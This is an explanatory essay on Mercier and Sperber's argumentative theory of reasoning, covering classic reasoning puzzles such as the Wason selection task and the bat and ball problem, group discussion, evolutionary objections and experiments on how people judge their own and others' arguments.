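# The argumentative theory of reasoning and why people often reason better together

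## What are reasoning problems, and why do people alone get them wrong?

Reasoning problems are short puzzles that psychologists use to study how people draw conclusions from given facts. The best-known ones require no special knowledge, and a few lines of logic or arithmetic prove the answer. Yet many people get them wrong when working alone, and on some puzzles nearly everyone does. Small groups that discuss the same puzzles often do much better. One possible explanation is the argumentative theory of reasoning. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed that the main function of reasoning is to produce arguments that convince others and to evaluate the arguments others offer. Much of the evidence for and against the theory comes from a handful of puzzles, three of which appear below.

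### Intuition and reasoning

People form most of their beliefs without noticing how. Someone hears a friend's voice on the phone and knows at once that the friend is upset, but cannot say how they know. Mercier and Sperber call such beliefs intuitive because the person is aware of the conclusion but not of any reasons for it. In reasoning, the person also attends to an argument, meaning the premises and how they support the conclusion. For example, a traveller reasons when she sees that it is ten past eleven, recalls that the last train leaves at eleven, and concludes that it has gone.

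Mercier and Sperber hold that reasoning itself depends on intuition, because a reasoner judges intuitively whether a premise supports a conclusion. Any argument ultimately rests on steps that simply look right, and a bad step can look right too.

Many psychologists describe the mind in terms of two systems. System 1 is fast, effortless and unconscious; System 2 is slow and deliberate, and is supposed to correct System 1's mistakes. Mercier (2025) explains in *Reasoning and Argumentation* that these theories attribute the usual wrong answers on tricky puzzles to System 1. The puzzles are a good test of System 2 because a wrong answer comes to mind almost immediately, and the person then has as much time as they like to find the mistake.

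### Three puzzles

The British psychologist Peter Wason devised the selection task in 1966. Four cards lie on a table and show E, K, 4 and 7. Every card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule holds for these four?

Most people choose E and 4, or E alone. The right choice is E and 7. Only one combination breaks the rule, a vowel with an odd number, so the cards worth turning are those that could turn out to have it:

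- E could have an odd number on the back, which would break the rule.
- K has no vowel, and the rule makes no claim about consonants.
- 4 fits the rule whatever is on the back. A vowel agrees with it, and a consonant doesn't matter.
- 7 could have a vowel on the back, which would break the rule.

*A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection* (Oaksford and Chater, 1994) cites early experiments in which only 4% of people chose correctly, while 46% took the equivalent of E and 4 and 33% took E alone. *The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) pooled 228 experiments and reported a higher figure of 19% for abstract rules like this one, but that percentage counts only people who made one of the four most common selections. In one of the experiments, 20 of 351 people chose correctly, which is 6% of all participants but 9% of those who made one of those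 four selections. The share of people who choose correctly is therefore hard to state more precisely than between one in twenty and one in five.

Performance depends heavily on what the rule is about. In the same meta-analysis, the share rises to 29% with everyday rules, such as which transport someone takes to which town, and to 64% with rules about permission. A typical permission rule is that anyone who drinks beer must be over 19. Each card stands for a drinker, with the age on one side and the drink on the other, and most people see that they should check the beer drinker and the under-age customer. But they are now looking for someone who breaks a rule they take as given, rather than testing whether a rule is true, so the improvement does not show that they can do the abstract task.

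The second puzzle needs only arithmetic. Someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball, and the price of the bat is exactly $1.00 higher than that of the ball. What is the price of the ball?

The ball costs five cents. If it costs *x*, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so 2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10 and *x* = 0.05. Ten cents comes to mind at once, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) gave this puzzle and two similar ones to 42 students in Paris. They then challenged 75 of the students' first answers. Across the three puzzles, 35 of those answers were right and 40 were wrong.

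The third puzzle is a logic problem from 1986. Paul looks at Linda, who looks at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is unmarried. Does a married person look at an unmarried person? The choices are yes, no and "cannot be determined".

Most people answer that it cannot be determined, since nobody has told them whether Linda is married. The correct answer is yes, whether she is or not. If Linda is married, she is a married person looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her. Trouche and colleagues gave the problem to 215 people online and counted an answer as correct only if the person could also justify it. Nineteen of them (9%) succeeded, as did 22% of 87 Swiss students.

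The intuition behind "cannot be determined" is reasonable, because a missing fact is usually a good reason to withhold an answer. In a control experiment, the same researchers asked instead whether a married person is looking at another *married* person. The answer now depends on whether Linda is married, so "cannot be determined" is correct, and 26 of 30 people chose it. Presumably many of them had the same thought that misleads people on the original problem, that a fact is missing.

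### Why people do not catch the mistake

People who get these problems wrong mostly feel that they got them right, so they have little reason to start again. In an experiment that Trouche and colleagues cite, people who answered ten cents to the bat and ball problem were more than 80% confident on average, and those who answered correctly were 95% confident. In their own online experiment with the married-person problem, people who gave the usual wrong answer were 75% confident, and people who gave the right one were 85% confident. Only 19 people gave the right answer, so that gap could be chance.

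This confidence probably comes in part from how easily the answer arrives. Valerjev notes in *Metacognitive Monitoring in Wason Selection Task* that solvers often can't tell whether they are right, and judge by cues such as how fluently the response came. That cue is misleading in puzzles of this kind, because the wrong answer comes more easily than the right one.

Thinking longer might still help if people used the time to look for objections, but they often look for reasons to support what they already believe. Psychologists call this tendency myside bias or, more commonly, confirmation bias. One participant in the research by Trouche and colleagues defended the answer of ten cents by arguing that "the bat costs $1, and since the sum is $1.10", the ball must cost ten cents. But the problem does not give the bat's price. The bat costs $1 only if the ball costs ten cents, so the argument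 assumes its conclusion. Someone looking for objections would subtract ten cents from $1 and see that the difference is ninety cents, not the $1 the problem requires.

A single justification can't establish a bias, because a person who had misread the puzzle might have written the same sentence. Drawing on experiments going back to the 1970s, Mercier and Sperber make the more general claim that people who reason about an intuitive conclusion tend to rationalize it rather than correct it.

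The usual error on the card task is different, although it is often called confirmation bias too. Few people hold an opinion about vowels and even numbers that they would want to defend. The psychologist Jonathan Evans offered a simpler explanation called "matching", in which people pick the cards that the rule mentions, the vowel and the even number.

### When can someone prove an answer to others?

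A group's ability to use a correct answer depends on whether the member who has it can show the others that it is correct. In 1980, the psychologist Patrick Laughlin used this distinction to define two kinds of task. An intellective task has an answer that people can show to be correct within a shared system such as logic or arithmetic. A judgmental task is a question of taste, value or uncertain judgment, on which a group can agree but nobody can prove an answer correct.

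In 1986 Laughlin and Ellis set out four conditions for a demonstrably correct answer. As Levine and Smith (2013), in *Group Cognition*, restate them:

1. The group agrees on the verbal or mathematical system that yields the answer.
2. The available information is enough to deduce the answer within that system.
3. At least one member knows the answer, and is both able and motivated to demonstrate it.
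4. The other members can recognize a correct answer when someone presents it.

The married-person problem normally meets all four conditions. It gives enough information, because the proof works without Linda's marital status. A member who has found the proof can explain it in two sentences, and the others can check both cases for themselves. The third condition excludes lucky guessers, such as the nine of the 215 people online who answered "yes" without a valid justification. In a discussion, they would have had no proof to show the others.

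The first condition can fail. One group of Swiss students rejected "yes" even though a member had found it alone. They followed the logic but did not accept the premise that everybody is either "married" or "not married", arguing that a widower or a person in a civil union might fit neither label. Trouche and colleagues accepted their answer as defensible.

The same group couldn't deduce which of two soups tastes better, even from a complete list of ingredients, because its members share no system for ranking soups. One member may have a strong preference and describe it well, but there is no correct answer for the others to recognize. The group can vote or give in to whoever cares most.

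Most real questions lie between the soup and the algebra. Levine and Smith treat demonstrability as a continuum, with algebra near the top and jury decisions near the bottom. A verdict may well be correct, since the defendant either did it or did not, but jurors can seldom prove it to each other. How demonstrable a task is also depends on the people. The proof about Linda demonstrates nothing to a listener who is too tired to follow it or doesn't care. Laboratory puzzles don't involve differences in expertise or work with many parts. *The Theory and Measurement of Expertise-Based Problem Solving in Organizational Teams* adds that the concept in its current form is a poor fit for lasting teams that have both.

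### Does the card task measure logic at all?

Some researchers dispute whether the selection task meets Laughlin and Ellis's first condition, agreement on the system. The standard scoring follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that observations can refute a general law but never confirm it. On that view, only the E and 7 cards are worth turning. Oaksford and Chater argue that Popper's standard is out of date, and that people treat the task as a choice of which data to collect.

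Their example is the hypothesis that eating tripe makes people sick. It is worth asking someone who ate tripe how they feel, and pointless to ask someone who avoided it. But it also seems sensible to ask a sick person, who corresponds to the 4 card, what they ate. If tripe eaters and sick people are both rare, a sick person is unlikely to have eaten tripe unless the two are connected. Asking a healthy person, who corresponds to the 7 card, will rarely reveal anything, because that person has almost certainly not eaten tripe.

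The model compares the hypothesis that the rule holds with the hypothesis that letters and numbers are unrelated. It measures uncertainty as −Σ *P* log₂ *P*, summed over the hypotheses, which comes to 1 bit when they are equally likely. The value of a card is the average amount by which turning it should reduce that uncertainty. If the rule holds, the E card must have an even number on the back. Suppose the chance of an even number is only 10% if the rule is false. An even number then turns up with probability 0.55 overall, and it raises the probability of the rule from 50% to 91%. An odd number, with probability 0.45, refutes the rule. The average uncertainty left is 0.24 bits, so the card is worth 0.76 bits.

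The same calculation for all four cards gives the values below, first with both properties rare, then with frequencies closer to those of real letters and digits.

| Card | Does logic require it? | Value in bits: vowels on 1 card in 10, even numbers on 1 in 10 of the cards without a vowel | Value in bits: vowels on 1 card in 5, even numbers on half of the cards without a vowel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
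| E | Yes | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| K | No | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | No | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 7 | Yes | 0.05 | 0.11 |

When the properties are rare, the best two cards are E and 4, the popular choice that logic counts as a mistake. With the second set of frequencies, the best two are E and 7, as in logic. The defence of the popular choice therefore depends on what Oaksford and Chater call the rarity assumption. On this assumption, people treat the properties in a rule as rare because they usually are in everyday life, and they do the same in a card game where half the numbers are even, so a habit that is sensible in general can give the wrong answer here.

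Evans and David Over called the model incorrect as a standard of rationality, and Donald Laming argued that a proper Bayesian analysis agrees with logic. The reply, *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996), rejects Laming's analysis and modifies the model to meet some of the other objections. A later review, *Optimal data selection*, maintains that some version of the model is still the best account of the task. Ragni and colleagues disagree. They counted at least 15 theories, called that number embarrassing, and set the 1994 model aside because it does not predict how often people make each selection. The theory that fitted best in their comparison was one that Johnson-Laird, a member of the team, had published with Wason in 1970. It attributes the errors to people's failure to see the importance of counterexamples. A critique quoted in *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* (2020) finds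 that the team's preferred model often fails to fit the data, and that the field is "still far from a much-needed theoretical winnowing".

When researchers report that groups do better than individuals on the selection task, they mean better by the standard of deductive logic. That standard is easiest to defend when the instructions ask only about the four cards on the table, because the card showing a 4 can't break the rule, whatever is on its back. The popular answers to the bat and ball problem and the Paul, Linda and Patrick problem have no comparable defense. If the ball costs ten cents, for example, the total is $1.20 under any theory of rationality.

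## What does the argumentative theory of reasoning claim, and is its account of evolution sound?

Mercier and Sperber ask what reasoning is for, as a biologist might ask what feet are for. The function of a trait is an effect that explains why the trait evolved and persisted, and one trait can have several functions. People walk and run on their feet, but a foot that rests flat on the ground suits walking better, which is strong evidence that walking is its main function. Mercier and Sperber likewise accept that reasoning can help someone who is thinking alone, but they claim that its strengths and weaknesses fit arguing better than solitary thought.

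The older view, which goes back to Descartes and the ancient Greeks, is that reasoning helps individuals reach better beliefs and decisions. If that were its main function, people should be good at catching their own mistakes, but many fail to do so on puzzles such as the bat and ball problem.

### From communication to argument

Communication lasts only if both sides gain from it, because speakers who gained nothing would stop talking and listeners who kept hearing falsehoods would stop listening. Some signals are guaranteed to be reliable. Antlers take a lot of energy to grow, so only a strong deer can grow large ones, and anyone who says "I am not mute" proves it by speaking. Most human messages have no such guarantee.

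Listeners therefore need what Mercier and Sperber call epistemic vigilance, the mental checks by which people decide whom and what to believe. One check is whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning. Three-year-olds take competence into account in a basic way, and children learn to distrust ill-meaning informants between the ages of three and six. The other check is whether the message fits what the listener already believes. If it doesn't fit and she has no reason to trust the speaker, she can reject it. Doing so protects her from liars, but she also loses true information, including information that would correct her mistakes.

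Suppose two strangers reach a fork in the road. One says the ford ahead is impassable and they should take the bridge. The other crossed the ford yesterday and sees no reason to trust him. He can't prove his honesty, but he can point out that it rained all night and that the river rises quickly after rain. She already knows both facts. It is now easier for her to change her mind about the ford than to accept these facts and reject his conclusion, and she doesn't have to trust him to change it.

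Mercier and Sperber propose that reasoning evolved for exchanges in which a speaker uses arguments to convince a listener. Producing arguments helps the speaker get across a message that the listener would otherwise have refused, and evaluating them lets the listener gain true information without becoming less vigilant.

### What the theory predicts

The theory predicts that people will be more biased when they produce arguments than when they evaluate them. A speaker who wants to convince someone has little use for reasons against his own view, so he should show a myside bias. A listener who wants to be well informed needs to tell good arguments from bad ones, so he should be more objective. The bias should favor a person's own views rather than confirm any claim he considers, so someone who disagrees with a claim should be quick to look for ways to refute it.

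The theory also predicts that people will be lazy when they produce reasons. In an interview with ProSocial World (2018), Mercier and Sperber explain that people don't bother to check whether the reasons they produce are good. The theory treats this as a sensible way to save effort. Mercier and Sperber argue in *Replies to Critics* (2019) that there is no point in searching for a better argument if the first one convinces the audience. If it fails, the audience will usually object, and the objection helps the speaker improve the argument.

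This arrangement works best when people disagree but all want the right answer. Each can then look for arguments for one solution and leave the others to find the flaws, which takes less effort than if everyone examined every solution. A person reasoning alone has to do both. A group whose members already agree does little better, because nobody criticizes the arguments and each member hears new reasons for their shared opinion. Later sections compare these predictions with experimental results.

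The remaining prediction is that when people have only weak intuitions about a choice, they should lean towards the option that is easiest to justify, even if it is not the best. In a 1989 experiment by Itamar Simonson, people chose between a cheap beer and a better, more expensive one. When he added a third beer that cost even more but was no better than the second, more people chose the second. The second beer was no more desirable than before, but people could now justify choosing it by saying that it was cheaper than the third and at least as good. The effect grew when people had to justify their choice.

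The psychologists Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb also found that having to justify a choice to others strengthened this effect. But the effect disappeared when they first prompted people to think about regret. Private reflection can apparently keep people from choosing something merely because it sounds good, which suggests that people reason better alone than the theory sometimes implies.

It is also not always clear which choice is the mistake. Mercier and Sperber cite an experiment in which people chose between two chocolates, one shaped like a cockroach and worth $2, the other shaped like a heart, a quarter of the weight and worth 50 cents. Most people (68%) chose the cockroach, although 54% thought they would enjoy the heart more. Mercier and Sperber call the popular choice "certainly the wrong one" and say people made it because disgust is hard to defend as a reason. The philosophers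 Peter Godfrey-Smith and Kritika Yegnashankaran reply that in the conditions under which humans evolved, the person who took the larger piece of food would have had the advantage.

### What changed in 2017

In their book *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Mercier and Sperber expanded the theory to say that people offer reasons to justify themselves as well as to convince others. A guest who explains why she left a dinner early wants her host to see that she behaved acceptably, and may not be arguing for any disputed claim. Mercier calls this version the interactionist theory of reason, because the exchange of reasons between people is central to it.

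The change is smaller than the new name suggests. The 2011 paper already explained odd decisions by people's need to justify them later, and Mercier and Sperber see no clear line between the two uses, since the same reason can serve for either. They also hold that the reasons people give for a belief or action usually played no part in producing it. But the wider theory is harder to refute, because a reason that convinces nobody can still count as a success if it makes the speaker look reasonable.

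Some critics accept the social function of reasoning but not the psychology Mercier and Sperber attach to it. Mercier and Sperber describe reason as a module, one specialized mental mechanism among many, which produces intuitions about reasons. The philosopher Kim Sterelny, in *Why reason?*, finds the evolutionary case persuasive but doubts the claims about modules. Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford, in *The enigma is not entirely dispelled*, ask in what sense, if any, reasoning is a module. Mercier and Sperber reply in *Why a modular approach to reason?* that the usual objections apply to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's idea of a module, not to theirs. Sterelny's position shows that the claim about evolution does not depend on this part of the theory.

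The theory also doesn't explain why people come up with wrong answers to the puzzles, though it might explain why they fail to correct them. Mascarenhas (2019), in *Review of Mercier and Sperber's The Enigma of Reason*, points out that the usual wrong answer to the bat and ball problem comes to people before they have considered any reasons. A social function may explain how they go on to defend that answer, but not why it occurred to them. Mercier and Sperber agree that their thesis covers only the handling of reasons.

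### Did reasoning evolve for thinking alone?

The evidence for the evolutionary claim is indirect. Biologists can sometimes test such claims with genetic data or by comparing how well individuals with different traits survive and reproduce. Mercier and Sperber rely instead on the match between the features of reasoning and its proposed function. They acknowledge that there can be hardly any archaeological evidence of early humans arguing, although anthropologists have often seen people argue in small traditional societies. Their case therefore depends on how close the match is, and it would be weaker if another function fit the same features.

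The obvious rival theory is that reasoning evolved for planning. Jonathan Evans, who proposed the matching explanation of the card task, wrote *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, a commentary published with the 2011 paper in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. He argues that learning from experience only lets animals repeat what worked before, whereas people can also imagine consequences that nobody has experienced. His examples are the restraint of governments with nuclear weapons since 1945 and the effort to anticipate climate change. He adds that people who solve unfamiliar problems well tend to score higher on tests of general intelligence and working memory.

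Mercier and Sperber don't deny that reasoning sometimes helps people deal with new situations, but they doubt that these occasional benefits explain why reasoning evolved or why it has a myside bias. Evans's examples of nuclear and climate policy don't settle the matter, because governments form these policies through long arguments among many people.

In Robert Sternberg's simpler case, two people argue well about whether a threat exists, and the one who wrongly ignores it dies. Sternberg concludes that natural selection must have favored true beliefs over persuasive arguments. But on Mercier and Sperber's account, people usually notice a threat such as a bear by intuition, and selection can favor accurate intuitions without favoring solitary reasoning. Truth also matters in their theory, since listeners benefit from evaluating what they hear only if it helps them accept true claims and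 reject false ones. Sternberg's case does show that an arguer who convinces himself can suffer badly for it. Darcia Narvaez adds everyday problems that seem to call for reasoning rather than intuition, such as working out why a hunt failed and what to do differently the next day. Hunters might well discuss that together, but nothing in the theory shows that they usually did.

A compromise is that reasoning evolved for argument and later took on other uses, which biologists call exaptation. Evans is willing to accept this, and the philosopher Keith Frankish explains how it could work. Sound arguments tend to be convincing and good decisions tend to be easy to defend, so an ability that serves argument will often serve private thought too. Even a myside bias could be useful in private. People need to stick to their plans, and someone who collects reasons for a decision today is partly arguing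 with her future self, who is then less likely to abandon it.

Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran, drawing on the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky, describe a related possibility in which children take part in discussions and gradually learn to conduct them in their heads. This internal reasoning has the structure of a dialogue, but its function is to help the individual reach conclusions. They also see a tension in the argumentative theory. If reasoning is for persuasion, discussion should make people defend their views more cleverly, yet in successful groups people change their minds. Mercier and Sperber have to answer that evaluating arguments is also part of reasoning's function, and that it serves the listener. Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran concede that the myside bias fits the argumentative theory better than theirs, since people who only want to reach the right conclusion have no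 good reason to prefer evidence for what they already believe.

In the 2011 theory, argument is the main function of reasoning but not necessarily the only one, so the theory is compatible with some private uses that arose later. The dispute is then about how much those uses have shaped reasoning since. Experiments today can show how well people reason alone, but they provide little evidence about which use came first.

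### Did it evolve for status or loyalty?

Other critics agree that reasoning evolved for social life but disagree about what people gained from it. In *Reasoning as a lie detection device*, Jean-Louis Dessalles objects that better shared knowledge can't explain why anyone speaks, because natural selection acts on individuals and a speaker who corrects other people's beliefs seems to give away a benefit. He suggests that people argue to show off. They gain status by publicly exposing a lie or an error, and those they accuse can keep their status by answering the charge. As evidence, he notes that people talk a lot about trivial matters and that the commentators would presumably be less eager to write if the journal left out their names.

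His objection is weaker against the individual steps of the argument than against the claim that reasoning benefits the group. The traveller who wants to take the bridge gains from persuading his companion, and she gains from judging his argument correctly. Mercier and Sperber treat reason as an adaptation of individuals rather than groups. The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes disputes this in *The enduring enigma of reason* (2018), from the opposite side to Dessalles. But Dessalles's proposal explains more easily than Mercier and Sperber's why people enjoy arguing when nothing depends on the outcome.

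David Pietraszewski sees argument partly as a way to negotiate conflicts of interest and partly as a way to coordinate. People who plan to act together need to share beliefs and goals, so agreeing with a claim can show whose side someone is on. If so, people should judge an argument by who makes it as much as by its content. Mercier and Sperber predict instead that a listener may put more effort into understanding someone she respects, but that with equal effort she should reach the same verdict whoever makes the argument. In an experiment they describe as preliminary, Trouche, Shao and Mercier gave people equally strong arguments from trusted and distrusted sources, and the source did not seem to affect how people evaluated the arguments.

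Karolina Prochownik similarly suggested in 2019 that people may use reasons to choose allies. Mercier and Sperber reply that a plain statement of opinion or a religious symbol can signal loyalty just as well, so signalling does not explain why humans have a special ability to handle reasons. They add that people may publicly reject an argument that privately troubles them, for example when it contradicts their party's platform. This makes it hard to tell the two accounts apart by watching political debates.

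### Is argument a cultural skill?

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes accepts that reasoning has a social function but is not convinced that genetic evolution gave it one. People might instead learn to reason with others by interacting with them. Sperber, in *Cecilia Heyes on the social tuning of reason*, replies that the two explanations are compatible. He compares reasoning with sex, which evolved for interaction between people even though humans learn much of what they know about it from each other. The comparison shows that learning does not rule out an evolved function, but it is not evidence that reasoning has one. Dutilh Novaes also proposes an alternative, which emphasizes how societies shape the exchange of arguments, and she disputes that myside bias is an adaptation.

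Studying children who are seldom taught to argue can help separate the two explanations. Mercier and Sperber note that in many societies adults seldom give children reasons and mostly just tell them what to do. Yet in a study by Castelain and colleagues, young Maya children could distinguish some stronger arguments from weaker ones. Mercier and Sperber accept Cathal O'Madagain's important objection that the children may have treated the reason as a separate piece of information, without understanding that it supported the conclusion. Even if they did understand, they could have learned from other children. The study suggests that children don't need explicit teaching to develop this ability, but it can't show that the ability is innate.

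Several commentators doubt that untrained people argue well. Christopher Wolfe cites research in which only about 35% of college students could identify the main claims and reasons in arguments, and 65% wrote essays that gave no reasons for their claims. Maralee Harrell argues that people need specific training to understand, evaluate and produce arguments well. Mercier and Sperber reply that some people perform poorly because the experimenter never objects, which gives them no reason to go beyond the first argument that comes to mind, and that they improve when they have to debate. This reply explains failures to produce good arguments better than it explains the students' failure to identify someone else's reasons.

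Wolfe also questions whether the myside bias helps arguers. In his experiments, readers rated essays more highly when the writer mentioned and rebutted the other side. Students ignored the other side just as often when arguing against their own opinion, and those who ignored it had often read texts from both sides. So their one-sidedness seems to reflect what they thought a good argument looks like. An essay is an unusual case, though, because the reader can't interrupt. In conversation, a speaker can wait for an objection before answering it.

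The psychologist Deanna Kuhn and her colleagues had middle-school students debate important issues over many months, using software that recorded what each side wrote. At first the students mostly stated their own views, but later they attacked their opponents' claims and answered counterarguments. They also wrote better essays on a new topic than a comparable group at the same school, and addressed both sides more often. Mercier and Sperber already describe anticipating objections as a skill that people acquire through culture and painstaking effort. But the more such practice improves solitary reasoning, the less anyone can infer about evolution from how badly untrained people reason alone.

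### What would count against the theory?

Evolutionary explanations can easily be made to fit whatever researchers have already found. Mercier and Sperber anticipate the charge that theirs is a "just so story". They concede that most of their predictions also follow from other theories and that they drew on existing work about motivated reasoning and decisions. Psychologists had documented the myside bias long before 2011, so it is weak evidence for a theory devised to explain it. The theory adds a reason why several known findings occur together: people are biased when they produce arguments, more objective when they evaluate them, and successful in groups that disagree.

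When Ira Noveck asked for clear ways to refute the theory, Mercier and Sperber named several findings that would count against it:

- People turn out to be deeply biased against good arguments that challenge their views, even when they only want to know the truth.
- The myside bias occurs throughout the mind, not only in reasoning, or some other function explains it better.
- Groups whose members disagree but want the right answer fail to adopt the best arguments more often than they succeed.
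- Mistakes that the theory attributes to the need for justification do not increase when people have to justify themselves, or occur just as readily in other animals.

The theory's distinction between producing and evaluating arguments is hard to apply. When supporters and opponents of the death penalty read studies of whether it deters crime, they judged the studies that contradicted their views to be badly done. Mercier and Sperber classify this apparently biased evaluation as production, because the readers were looking for counterarguments. The explanation is plausible, but if every biased evaluation counts as production, no experiment can refute the claim that the bias lies in production. To test that claim, researchers would have to decide before an experiment whether it measures production or evaluation.

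The third has known exceptions. Suppose a man buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it again for $90. He has made $10 twice, or $20 in all. Many people subtract $10 because he bought the horse back for more than he had sold it for. In experiments by Laura Macchi and Maria Bagassi, people who made this mistake did not change their minds when they saw the correct solution, unless the explanation also addressed the source of the error. Mercier and Sperber answer that the experiments involved no group discussion, and that the correct sum was already part of these people's own calculation, so repeating it told them nothing new. They admit that the theory needs extra assumptions to explain such failures, and that it would be "in trouble" if failures were more common than successes.

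Much of what the theory says about discussion would hold even if its evolutionary claim were false. If people argue one-sidedly but judge other people's arguments fairly, a group whose members disagree has an advantage, whether they inherited those habits or learned them. Drew Khlentzos and Bruce Stevenson, for example, explain the success of groups on the card task without giving reasoning a special argumentative function. They argue that the members share a goal, and that discussion exposes them to more hypotheses and the reasons for them. Group experiments can therefore show that discussion works without showing that reasoning evolved for it. The origin of these habits matters more for predicting how people who haven't been studied will reason. If arguing one-sidedly and judging fairly are mainly products of culture, some societies may lack these habits and different schooling might remove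 them. If they evolved as Mercier and Sperber suppose, they should appear, to some degree, wherever people argue.

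## Do people judge others' arguments better than their own?

The argumentative theory predicts that people will be easy on the arguments they produce and demanding about the ones they hear. *Natural born arguers*, a paper on what the theory means for teaching, argues that myside bias alone can't explain why people stick with the wrong answer of ten cents on the bat and ball problem, because they would find the mistake in any argument for it if they checked properly.

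It is hard to compare how people judge their own and other people's arguments, because the arguments usually differ in quality. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* by having people judge the same argument twice, first as its author and then as if a stranger had written it.

### The same argument, judged twice

In the first experiment, 237 Americans solved five short logic problems online. They chose one of five answers to each problem and wrote down their reason. McRaney (2022) describes one of the problems in *How Minds Change*. Participants were told that a grocery store sells many kinds of fruit and that some of its apples are not organic, and were asked what follows about its fruit. The correct answer is that some of the fruit is not organic.

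Participants then saw all five problems again. Each time, the screen reminded them of their earlier answer and showed a different answer with an argument for it, supposedly from another participant. They could keep their answer or change it. On one problem, the researchers swapped the two answers, so that each person's own answer and argument appeared as the other participant's. People who had answered wrongly read that they had chosen the correct answer, and people who had answered correctly read that they had chosen the most common wrong one.

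Afterwards the researchers explained the trick and asked who had noticed it. About half said they had, though only a third of those in the first experiment could identify the problem. The researchers excluded everyone who claimed to have noticed.

The second experiment, with 174 people, began with an added round in which participants gave a quick, intuitive answer. They then wrote an argument for that answer and could change their answer. Of the 86 people in the final analysis, 19 changed their answer to the problem that the researchers would later alter. They gave up right answers (24%) about as often as wrong ones (20%), so writing a justification did not help them tell one from the other. They judged the argument more selectively when it seemed to be a stranger's.

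| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Said they had noticed the swap | 53% | 46% |
| People in the final analysis | 108 | 86 |
| Rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when it supported a wrong answer | 66% (42 of 64) | 69% (34 of 49) |
| Rejected it when it supported the right answer | 41% (18 of 44) | 43% (16 of 37) |

The overall rejection rate is less impressive than it looks, because someone who paid no attention and kept the answer labeled as her own would count as having rejected the argument. The share of correct answers also rose, from 41% to 62% in the first experiment, but for everyone who had been wrong, the swap had labeled the right answer as theirs. If all 108 people had kept the answer labeled as their own, 59% would have been correct.

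The better evidence is that participants rejected bad arguments about 25 percentage points more often than good ones, since inattentive people would have rejected both equally often. But people who had been wrong now saw the right answer labeled as their own, and some may have rejected their old argument because they recognized that answer as right, without finding any flaw in the argument. Participants also rejected more than 40% of their own good arguments.

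Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* adds that people who noticed the trick tended to have done well on the logic problems, so the remaining participants may not have been paying much attention. In the first experiment, 64% of those who had solved the altered problem said they noticed, compared with 41% of those who had not. The results therefore describe weaker reasoners better than stronger ones. No other team appears to have published a direct replication.

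### Is it the stranger or the disagreement?

The swap changed two things: the argument seemed to come from someone else, and it supported an answer the participant no longer took to be hers. Trouche and colleagues think the second change mattered more, because people check an argument superficially whenever they agree with its conclusion, whoever made it. If so, people judge others' arguments better only when they disagree with the conclusions.

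People's beliefs about where an answer came from can also affect how well they reason about it, though not in the same way for everyone. Mata, Fiedler and colleagues (2013), in *Reasoning about others' reasoning*, asked people to examine answers to reasoning problems, and sometimes told them that the answers came from other people. Participants who considered others more biased than themselves reasoned better when told this, while the rest tended to reason worse.

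*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026), a study mainly about AI models, also had 195 Americans solve school mathematics problems and grade solutions to such problems. They solved 80.8% of the problems and correctly graded 83.1% of the sound solutions, but only 74.5% of those that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. They were thus slightly less accurate at judging these solutions than at solving problems, the reverse of what a simple version of the asymmetry would suggest. But anyone who had worked out the answer already agreed with the conclusion, and according to the theory, people tend to be careless about arguments whose conclusions they accept. Participants did little better than chance when a solution left out a necessary step, perhaps because they filled it in themselves or didn't think the omission deserved a lower grade.

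### What makes an argument strong?

Logic provides a standard for judging the fruit problem, but most everyday arguments are not logically valid, and many are still good. In *The rationality of informal argumentation* (2007), the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford used probability theory instead. On their Bayesian account, an argument is strong if its evidence is much more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. A listener should multiply her odds on the claim by the ratio of the first probability to the second.

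Textbooks often list arguments from a lack of evidence as fallacies, such as the argument that a drug is safe because a trial found no side effects. Two arguments of this form can differ greatly in strength, depending on how likely the trial was to detect harm. If a safe drug never shows side effects and a large trial would detect a harmful drug 80% of the time, a trial that finds none is five times as likely if the drug is safe (probability 1) as if it is harmful (0.2). A listener who was 50% confident that the drug is safe should then move to odds of 5 to 1, or 83%. If the trial was so small that it would detect only 10% of harmful drugs, the ratio is 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and she should move only to 53%. A circular argument has a ratio of 1, because repeating a claim adds no evidence for it.

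What a listener should conclude also depends on what they believed before. After the large trial, someone who thought the drug was 10% likely to be safe should move to 36%, and someone who started at 90% should move to 98%. The two can agree on the strength of the argument and still disagree about the drug, so a person who rejects a conclusion may still have judged the argument for it correctly.

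According to research reviewed in *The Argumentative Theory* (Mercier, 2016), people's judgments of everyday arguments broadly follow such standards. For example, people give less weight to an appeal to authority when the authority is not an expert or has a conflict of interest. On issues people care about, good arguments also change their minds much more than weak ones do.

### Can young children do it?

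Children show some of this ability early. In one experiment that Mercier describes, three-year-olds heard two characters explain where a dog had gone. One said it went this way because he had seen it go in this direction. The other said it went this way because it went in this direction. The children tended to believe the first, but they may not have noticed that the second argument was circular. They may have trusted the first speaker only because he said he had seen the dog. O'Madagain raised the same difficulty about the study of Maya children.

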